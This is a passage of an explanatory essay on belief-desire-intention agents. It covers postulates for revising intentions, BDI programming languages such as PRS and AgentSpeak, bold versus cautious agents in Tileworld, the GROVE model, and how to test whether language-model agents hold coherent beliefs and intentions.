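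| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | (ψ, I′) is coherent | The new intentions fit the beliefs |
| P2 | If (ψ, {i}) is coherent, then i ∈ I′ | The agent adopts the new intention if it is feasible by itself |
| P3 | If (ψ, I ∪ {i}) is coherent, then I ∪ {i} ⊆ I′ | If everything fits, the agent drops nothing |
| P4 | I′ ⊆ I ∪ {i} | The agent adds nothing except the new intention |
| P5 | If I′ ⊂ I″ ⊆ I ∪ {i}, then (ψ, I″) is not coherent | The agent drops no more than it has to |

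P3 is redundant because, if all the intentions are jointly coherent, P5 rules out any smaller set and P4 rules out any other. New beliefs must also be consistent, because no intentions are coherent with a contradiction, which would make P1 impossible to satisfy.

Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cook at time 1, and its owner tells it to buy cleaning equipment at time 1. Bobby can afford the equipment if it buys nothing else, so by P2 it must adopt the new intention. It has to drop the intention to cook, because it can't intend two actions for the same step, and the intention to buy food, because it can't afford both purchases. By P4 it can't add anything else, so it ends up intending only to buy equipment. Its strong beliefs don't change, but it no longer weakly believes that it will have food at time 1.

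Van Zee and colleagues prove that a method of revision satisfies all the postulates exactly when it can be described by a ranking of trees and a *selection function* γ. As in Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem, the agent moves to the closest trees in which the new belief is true. The function then selects the new intentions in light of the revised beliefs ψ′:

I′ = γ_I(Mod(ψ′), i)

Here Mod(ψ′) is the set of trees in which ψ′ is true. Because time never ends, there may be no single sentence that sums up everything the agent believes about the future. Van Zee and colleagues' proof therefore considers only what happens up to some fixed time. With finitely many actions and basic facts, this leaves finitely many trees to rank.

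The theorem is more informative about beliefs than about intentions. The selection function only has to meet five conditions that restate P1 to P5, so an agent's choices among its old intentions need not follow any consistent ranking.

The result can also depend on whether the agent receives its news all at once. Suppose a woman intends to go to the dentist and then eat out. She learns that she can't eat after seeing the dentist, and a friend invites her to a film at the time of the meal. If she hears both at once, she drops only the meal, since she can go to the dentist and then the film. If she hears about the restriction first, she has to drop either the dentist or the meal. She may drop the dentist, and when the invitation arrives she has to drop the meal too, which leaves only the film. She would avoid this if she put off the first choice until she heard about the film.

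### Repeated revision

For repeated revision, van Zee and colleagues add four conditions that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997. Under the first two, if a later message implies or contradicts an earlier one, the agent should end up believing what it would have believed after the later message alone. The other two protect earlier information. If the agent would believe the earlier message after receiving only the later one, it must still believe it after receiving both. If the agent would not reject the earlier message after receiving only the later one, it must not reject it after receiving both.

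One method that meets all these conditions gives each possibility a rank, with 0 for whatever the agent considers most plausible. When the agent learns something, it lowers the ranks of the possibilities where this is true, all by the same amount, until the lowest is 0. It raises the others by 1. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 1, and then learns that it can't afford both:

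| What Bobby can afford | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Either one, but not both | 1 | 0 |
| Only the cheaper one | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 3 | 2 |

Bobby now believes it can afford the food or the equipment, but not both. The method then goes through Bobby's old intentions from earliest to latest and keeps each one that still fits, so it keeps the food and drops the equipment. This order is easy to compute but ignores importance. For example, an agent that could not keep both a noon haircut and a one o'clock flight would give up the flight.

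If Bobby's owner then puts more money in its account and tells it so, Bobby will again believe that it can afford both. But its intention to buy the equipment won't return, because P4 allows only its current intentions and the new one. Bobby can recover the belief because the ranking keeps possibilities it has rejected, but it has no such record of dropped intentions. Van Zee and colleagues left goals out to keep the theory simple, and note that an agent with goals could replace an intention instead of just discarding it. If Bobby had stored the goal of a clean house, its planner would have had a reason to schedule the purchase again.

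### New orders and a bank robbery

P2 requires the agent to adopt any new intention that is feasible by itself, even if it must drop older ones. If Bobby plans to collect its owner's heart medicine at five o'clock and a child orders it to fetch ice cream at five, it abandons the plan to collect the medicine. Van Zee and colleagues assume that the planner has already decided to adopt the new intention, just as theories of belief revision assume that the agent has decided to accept new information. But the planner can't decide this sensibly unless it knows which old intentions it would lose. It could find out by first trying the revision on a copy of the databases.

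The postulates also don't determine which old intentions to drop. Suppose that after adopting a new intention, Bobby has enough money left either for the medicine or for a magazine and some sweets. He can't afford to add anything to either set, so P5 allows both. A designer could have the selection function compare them using the values and costs of Grant and colleagues. The function would satisfy all five postulates as long as it chose only among the sets they allow.

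The third version of Bobby would do somewhat better under this theory. If it were ordered to clean the house at two o'clock, when it had planned to shop, it would drop the shopping trip but still intend to cook at six, as long as it could shop at three instead. The planner could then add a trip at three, which P4 doesn't allow the databases to do.

Bobby can keep its plan to cook because the definition of coherence allows any action in the unplanned steps. An unwelcome consequence is that Bobby can come to weakly believe it will do something it never intended to do. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0, and its planner adds an intention to buy equipment at time 2. Bobby can't afford both, but it could rob a bank at time 1. The plan is therefore coherent, so by P3 Bobby must keep both intentions. If it strongly believes that it can make both purchases only by robbing the bank, it now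 weakly believes that it will rob the bank.

Van Zee and colleagues suggest giving Bobby the strong belief that it will never rob a bank. They write that Bobby would then refuse to adopt the intention to buy equipment. By P2, however, it would have to adopt that intention and drop the one to buy food, since it can afford the equipment without the food. That result is acceptable, but the method turns a prohibition into a prediction, which Bobby might revise if it heard that robots like it do sometimes rob banks. Van Zee and colleagues recognise that such a belief can change, and add that a designer could remove the action. A simpler solution would be to let only permitted actions fill the unplanned steps. Bobby could then know that it was able to rob a bank without relying on this in its plans. That knowledge might be useful to a robot that guards a bank.

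A further limitation is that the agent must keep or drop each intention whole. In *On the Revision of Dynamic Intention Structures*, Ortiz and Hunsberger describe Adam, who intends to get a car for a trip by renting one and has picked out a particular car. If he decides to borrow a car instead, he should still intend to get one. If he had already planned to rent that car so that his children could move some furniture, he should change only which car he rents for them. Ortiz and Hunsberger therefore store the parts of an intention separately and give them different priorities. The agent tries hardest to keep the structure of the plan, then general constraints, such as that Adam must rent a car, and lastly particular choices, such as which car. If the time were stored as one of these particular choices, an agent could also move an intention to another time without dropping it.

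### Should an order change what the agent believes?

Van Zee and colleagues never let a new intention change the agent's strong beliefs, but Grant and colleagues allow it. When the traveller's wife asks him to buy a present at the airport, he concludes that he can buy one there. Agents in Grant and colleagues' model often need such a new belief, because they may intend an action only if they believe they can perform it. Bobby may intend an action as long as none of its beliefs rules it out, so it can accept many orders without changing its strong beliefs.

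The two theories differ most when the agent believes it can't carry out an order. Suppose Bobby's owner tells it to buy milk at once from a shop that Bobby believes is closed. By P1, Bobby can't adopt the intention. An agent that changed its beliefs to fit the order would instead conclude that it could buy milk there. This might be right, since the owner may have just seen that the shop was open. But if the owner had forgotten what day it was, the agent would make a wasted trip.

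An order is therefore sometimes evidence, depending on what the person giving it is likely to know. The two-step revision can account for this because its input may include a belief as well as an intention, so the planner could send "the shop is open" along with "buy milk". This seems better than changing beliefs automatically, because the planner can first consider whether the owner is likely to know that the shop is open. The planner can also leave the belief out when it came up with the intention itself, since such an intention is no evidence that the shop is open.

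The theories also differ on when an agent should give up a plan that still works. In Grant and colleagues' example, the traveller switches from the taxi to the bus after a phone call from his colleague, because the bus plan has become better by 50. An agent that follows P3 keeps the taxi, since the call didn't make that plan impossible. This agent is therefore more committed to its plans than the traveller when it receives new information. But it gives them up more readily than he does when it receives new orders, because P2 lets any feasible order displace even its most valuable plan.

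### Uncertain outcomes and shared plans

Coherence requires only that a plan could succeed, however unlikely that is. Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2024) give the example of Theo in *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*. Theo has five dollars and intends to go to a concert tomorrow. A ticket costs five dollars. If he goes to the ticket office today, he has at least a 90% chance of getting one. If he stays at home, there is at most a 1% chance that the venue will post him a free ticket. He also considers buying a five-dollar drink tomorrow. He could do both if a free ticket arrived, so the two intentions are coherent in the earlier sense.

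Motamed and colleagues instead call an agent's intentions coherent only if some way of acting would achieve them all with a probability above a threshold θ, which the designer chooses. If θ is 5%, Theo can't intend both. The new intention takes precedence, so he gives up the concert. Weak beliefs depend on the same threshold. While Theo intends to go to the concert, he weakly believes that he will have spent his money, because the only likely way to get in is to buy a ticket. If a friend tells him that the band has become famous and tickets are almost certainly sold out, he can no longer coherently intend to go.

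This theory also lets an agent intend more than single actions at fixed times. For example, it might intend to keep applying for jobs until it gets one. The postulates for intentions closely follow those for beliefs, and Motamed and colleagues prove that they correspond to a ranking of sufficiently likely outcomes. The postulates therefore give the choice of intentions the kind of structure that the earlier selection function lacked. An algorithm can always determine whether a set of intentions is coherent, but Motamed and colleagues' only bound on its memory use grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas.

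A single threshold for the whole plan can be too strict, though. Suppose an agent has many unrelated errands, each with a 95% chance of success, and θ is 50%. It can intend thirteen of them, because the chance that all thirteen succeed is about 51%. With a fourteenth the chance falls to about 49%, so the agent has to drop one, although failing at one errand wouldn't affect the others. It would be better to apply the threshold separately to each group of intentions that depend on one another, such as buying the ingredients and cooking the dinner.

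In 2026 Motamed and colleagues extended this approach to intentions that groups of agents share, as in a group calendar. Their logic describes what each group can achieve by coordinating its members' actions, and they again prove theorems in the style of Katsuno and Mendelzon. Groups need their own test of coherence because plans that are feasible separately may not be feasible together. For example, if two household robots share a budget that covers only one purchase, one robot's intention to buy food and the other's to buy equipment are each coherent on their own, but the robots can't carry out both.

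## Can such an agent be built, and do today's AI systems resemble one?

Programmers have built BDI agents since the 1980s. An early example is the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff and Lansky (1987) describe in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*. They used it to control Flakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI, in a scenario set on a space station. An astronaut sends the robot to get a wrench. On the way, it detects a warning light for one of the station's jets, deals with the fault, and then goes back to fetching the wrench.

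PRS has a database of beliefs, a set of current goals, a library of procedures, and a stack of the procedures it has started, which serve as its intentions. The steps of a procedure are subgoals, so the robot can start on a task before working out the details, as Bratman recommends in his planning theory. A goal in PRS describes a stretch of time, and the robot may aim to make something true by the end of that stretch or to keep it true throughout, so PRS already used the histories that Doyle left to later papers.

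### How a BDI program runs

In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a programming language based on systems like PRS. A program in this language consists mainly of beliefs and *plan rules*. Each rule specifies an event, a context condition and a list of steps. John's program might have these four:

| Event | Context condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| New goal: warm flat | The window is open | Achieve the goal "window shut", then turn on the heater |
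| New goal: warm flat | The window is not open | Turn on the heater |
| New goal: window shut | The motor works | Run the motor |
| New goal: window shut | John is in | Message John |

Suppose John asks for a warm flat while the window is open. His request is an event that matches the first two rules. The program's beliefs satisfy only the first rule's context condition, so it adopts that rule's plan as a new intention. The plan's first step is a subgoal, which creates another event. The program picks one of the last two rules and puts that rule's plan on top of the first plan. An intention is therefore a stack of plans, with the original plan at the bottom. When the program finishes the top plan, it removes it and continues with the one below.

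*BDI Agent Architectures* (De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) describes the cycle that most of these languages share. The agent collects new events, updates its beliefs, selects plans for the events, and executes one step of an intention. It then repeats the cycle, so it can respond to new events between any two steps. If the motor jams, many of the languages make the agent try another plan for the same subgoal, such as messaging John. If no plans are left, the agent looks for another way to achieve the goal above it.

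### What the programmer has to supply

These languages store beliefs and intentions separately, but they enforce few of the constraints that the theories place on them. Most store only positive facts, so a program can't store "the window is open" together with its negation. De Silva and colleagues point out that such beliefs are always consistent, but this guarantee is weak because the program can still store "the window is open" and "the window is shut" as unrelated facts unless the programmer prevents it.

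The largest omission in belief-desire-intention programming languages is a way to choose among desires. Goals in these languages are usually ones the agent has already adopted, and most of the languages don't help it decide whether to adopt a goal. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) doesn't distinguish desires from goals, because its robot adopts every task in a fixed set, and notes that designers often simplify in this way. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a general scheme in which a filter turns desires into intentions if they are realistic and achievable. But such a filter doesn't help an agent choose between desires that are achievable separately but not together.

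The comparative attitudes are mostly missing too. When several plans apply, many languages pick one arbitrarily or take whichever comes first in the program. Some, including Jason, an extension of AgentSpeak, can take one step from each intention in turn. Suppose John's program also has the goal of fresh air, with a plan to open the window and then wait ten minutes. The heater won't start while the window is open. The program shuts the window for warmth, opens it for fresh air, and then can't turn on the heater, although either plan would have worked alone. De Silva and colleagues describe schedulers that avoid such conflicts by working out what each plan needs and changes, or by simulating different orders.

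Languages also differ in how they define a goal. A *declarative* goal is a condition to bring about, and the agent drops it once it believes the condition is true. A *procedural* goal is something to do, whatever the agent believes. If the goal is to close a window and the wind blows it shut first, a program with a declarative goal does not run the motor, but one with a procedural goal runs it anyway.

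The theorems about BDI logics therefore don't automatically apply to BDI programs, even though Rao helped to create both a BDI logic and the programming language AgentSpeak(L). Leask summarises two comparisons with Rao and Georgeff's principles. Rafael Bordini and colleagues found that AgentSpeak(L) agents can intend things that are impossible. Wayne Wobcke found that agents like PRS can put off an intention for ever, because they may always have a higher-value plan to execute.

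### Bold and cautious agents

A programmer also has to decide how often the agent should reconsider its intentions. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and the agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a *cautious* one reconsiders at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured what share of the available points each agent won. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast and planning took little time.

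An example shows why both factors matter. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, and a step and a round of planning each take one unit of time. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 11 units, while the cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 20. If the hole disappears just after the third step, the cautious agent can start planning for another hole after 6 units, but the bold agent carries on to the end and starts after 11. The bold agent is 9 units faster when the hole stays and 5 units slower when it disappears, so caution saves time on average only if holes disappear on more than 9/14 of trips (about 64%). If planning takes only a quarter as long as a step, the threshold falls to about 26%.

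An agent can do better than either by checking only whether its hole is still there. It walks without replanning, like the bold agent, but turns away as soon as the hole disappears. Kinny and Georgeff also found that agents were more effective when they responded to particular events of this kind. Cariani's proposal for a quick test before reconsidering follows the same idea. The test is easy to write for Tileworld, where the programmer knows which events matter, but those events may be hard to list in advance for a household robot.

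### Choosing among complete courses of action

Before every action, an agent in Leask's GROVE model works out which complete course of action would be best from that point on, so the model has no separate rule for when to reconsider. The agent first expands each goal into all the sequences of actions that could achieve it, choosing a plan for every subgoal. It then interleaves these sequences in every possible way. It rejects any course in which one step would spoil the conditions for a later one, any it can't carry out in the present circumstances, and any that works towards something it has already achieved. The agent takes the first step of a course it most prefers, then repeats the process.

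In the example of warmth and fresh air, each goal requires two steps, which the program can interleave in six ways. Only two of these work. The program can air the flat and then heat it, or heat it and then air it. If it prefers to end up with a warm flat, it airs the flat first. It needs no special rule about windows to avoid the conflict.

In GROVE, an agent's intentions are the goals that it achieves in *all* its most preferred courses. If it achieves a goal in only some of them, it may commit to that goal later. Intentions therefore follow from the agent's beliefs, goals, preferences and past actions, and aren't stored separately. This makes it hard to represent the walker who chose the coast path over an equally good path in the hills. Until she acts on her choice, such as by booking the inn, GROVE treats both paths as equally good and has no record of her decision.

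Leask proves that these agents satisfy the first four rationality conditions of Grant and colleagues. They also satisfy the fifth, that no other set of intentions is better, if they rank courses of action by the value of the goals achieved minus the cost of the remaining steps. Two of the conditions require consistent beliefs and consistent goals. GROVE satisfies these easily because it represents beliefs and goals as simple facts without negation, so "window open" and "window shut" don't count as contradictory.

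The proof also has a gap. GROVE lets an agent leave out the steps for a subgoal, which is useful if the subgoal has already come true by itself, but the printed definition allows this even when it hasn't. Suppose the plan for a warm flat is to send the motor a "shut" command, which the program can do at any time, and then to achieve the subgoal of having the heater on. Leaving out the subgoal gives the program a plan that costs less and still counts as achieving warmth. The program sends the command, and the flat stays cold. If sending the command again costs less than turning on the heater, the program will prefer to do that, and it may go on sending commands for ever. To close the gap, the definition could let the agent leave out a subgoal only if it believes the subgoal is already true or expects an earlier step to make it true.

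Leask also compares GROVE with a model by James Harland and colleagues, in which a separate component decides when to activate, suspend or drop each goal. If nothing unexpected happens, Harland's agent can copy anything a GROVE agent does. A GROVE agent can't copy everything Harland's agent does, because Harland's agent may carry out one plan even though this makes another impossible. But if the world changes so that the second half of a plan becomes impossible after the first half is done, and later becomes possible again, a GROVE agent can continue from where it stopped. Harland's agent would have dropped the goal and would have to start the plan again.

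GROVE's drawback is that it considers so many courses. Two ten-step plans can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.5 trillion. The number of ways to carry out a single goal also grows fast, and Leask's formula underestimates it. Suppose each goal has two plans, and each plan has two subgoals, down to a second layer of subgoals. A complete course then involves 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices of plan, which gives 128 possibilities. The formula adds two subgoals for each layer instead of doubling their number, so it gives 5 choices and 32 possibilities.

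Leask therefore proposes a bounded version, in which the agent samples courses at random and follows the best one it finds. If the agent would accept anything in the best 1% of courses, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including an acceptable course. But conflicts can make acceptable courses rare. In Leask's simplified model of conflict, a course fails if two "critical" steps are next to each other. With 20 ordinary steps and 5 critical ones, about 38% of the possible orders avoid this, but the share falls to about 1% with 10 critical steps.

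The bounded agent draws a new sample before every action, so it may find an excellent plan, take one step, and then abandon the plan because the next sample doesn't include it. A designer could prevent this by always adding the rest of the current plan to the sample. The stored plan would then be an intention, kept to save thinking, as Bratman, Israel and Pollack proposed.

### Explicit attitudes around a language model

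Many of today's AI agents use a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, to decide what to do and to operate other software. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) shows how the parts of such an agent correspond to a BDI design. The agent's beliefs are its memory and its record of the state of the world, its desires are its goals and constraints, and its intentions are its active plans and the tool calls it has queued.

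The correspondence is useful only if the system enforces the difference between these stores. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* proposes that the language model should generate candidate beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules determine what the agent adopts, keeps and revises. An *adoption filter* might require a feasibility check or a person's approval before a goal becomes an intention. An *execution monitor* checks whether the circumstances still support the plan, and a *reconsideration policy* specifies when to plan again, which determines how bold or cautious the agent is.

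Suppose John's program works this way, and John sends the message "Off to Lisbon, back Friday." The model suggests the belief that he is away until Friday. This conflicts with the program's stored belief that he is in, so a rule replaces the old belief with the new one. The model then drafts a plan to switch off the heater, but the adoption filter rejects it because John has a standing instruction to keep the pipes from freezing. The language model interprets an ordinary message, which hand-written rules do badly, while the rules revise beliefs and filter plans, which the model might do unreliably. Such an agent resembles Doyle's quite closely, since its constitution is outside the network and a designer can inspect it.

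Other designs give the model a larger role. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which beliefs and the context conditions of plans are sentences in ordinary language. A model trained to recognise entailment checks whether the beliefs support a plan's context condition, so the programmer doesn't have to predict a belief's exact wording. For example, the belief that everyone has gone out might satisfy a plan's condition that the flat is empty.

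However, a trained judge of entailment needn't obey the axioms of Doyle's constitutive logic. It may judge that A entails B and that B entails C, but that A doesn't entail C. A designer could make the program accept every conclusion it can reach by a chain of judgements, but errors would then accumulate. If each judgement is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of ten is free of errors only about 60% of the time. The program also needs entailment judgements to detect conflicts such as that between "John is out" and "John is asleep in his bedroom", since neither is worded as the negation of the other. So even though the program's beliefs are explicit, its rules may fail to detect inconsistencies among them.

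A label alone also doesn't make something an intention. Suppose a program keeps a list called "intentions", but the language model that chooses its actions never reads the list. In Doyle's theory, an attitude is an intention because of its role in the agent, and this list has no role. Changing an entry tests whether a list has such a role. If John's program lists an intention to order milk and someone replaces "milk" with "bread", the program should order bread. If it still orders milk, its real intention, if it has one, is somewhere else.

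### Attributing attitudes to the network itself

One can also ask whether the network itself has beliefs, desires and intentions, regardless of what the surrounding program stores. The evidence has to come from the network's behaviour or internal activity, and producing sentences about attitudes isn't enough. For example, *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025) includes a prompt with a conversation and an instruction to list possible sets of one belief, one desire and one intention for a character. The model's responses are guesses about the character. They become the character's attitudes if the program uses them to control what the character does, but they don't show what the model itself believes or wants.

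To infer a model's beliefs and desires separately from its choices, a tester has to vary one while holding the other fixed. A model that recommends taking an umbrella may consider rain likely, or it may give great weight to staying dry. The tester can vary the forecast to find the chance of rain at which the recommendation changes. This should be 50% with the walker's first set of utilities (5 for carrying the umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for staying dry with free hands) and about 67% with the second (4, 2 and 8). The tester can then use these utilities to predict the model's choices when the weather is already known. If the predictions fail, the split between beliefs and desires may only redescribe the original answers.

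Intentions need a different test, because an agent can intend to do something without preferring it to the alternatives. A tester could let the model choose between two equally good routes, then see whether it plans for the chosen route and turns down conflicting offers. A language model usually receives the earlier conversation again with each new message, so its decision may exist only as text. If deleting the sentence that states the decision makes the model choose afresh, the intention was stored in the text. Doyle's agent similarly uses its surroundings as a memory. A designer may be happy with this arrangement, since text is easier to inspect than a network.

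To test how a model revises its beliefs, one could give it the conflicting beliefs about the rain and the windowsill. The model has to give one up, but a test that accepts only one answer checks for a particular revision policy. A better test of the general theory is to add a belief that conflicts with none of the others, such as that John has bought a lamp, and check that the model's other answers stay the same.

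### What would a failed test show?

If a program's attitudes are in an explicit store, a failed coherence test shows a fault in how the program is built. Suppose John's program has stored the circular preferences about heat that it got from John, his guest and his landlord. The designer can find out where each preference came from and add a rule to resolve the conflict. The failure is no reason to doubt that the program has preferences, provided they play the right part in its choices.

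The same circle in preferences inferred from a network's answers could have several causes. The network may have no stable preferences about heat. It may have them but make mistakes in answering, or the three questions may have differed in ways that affect its preferences. The questions may also have come up in three separate conversations. Doyle's consistency conditions apply to the attitudes an agent holds at one moment, and a network may be in a different state in each conversation. Each state could be consistent even though the answers together form a circle. That consistency wouldn't make the system safe to rely on, since someone who could move it from one conversation to the next could still exploit it as a money pump.

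The rate of circular answers can help to separate some of these explanations. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three options, but each time it compares two of them, it has an independent 10% chance of contradicting that ranking. Its answers will form a circle for 9% of such triples, compared with 25% if it answered at random. A rate near 9% is compatible with stable preferences and some noise, but a low rate doesn't prove that the model has preferences. A model that always picked the option whose name came first in the alphabet would never produce a circle, yet it would have no reason to do anything about the heater unless asked.

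Evidence from inside the network raises a similar problem. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small program that estimates from the network's activity whether the network treats a sentence as true. Suppose a probe gives "the window is open" a probability of 0.8 and "the window is not open" a probability of 0.7. The two should add up to 1, but the fault may lie in the probe, which may have learned to detect something else, such as whether people often write a sentence. To show that the probe has found a belief, researchers would have to change the activity it reads and check that the network then acts as though the window were open or shut. If it does, and the two readings still conflict, the case that the network's beliefs are incoherent is much stronger.
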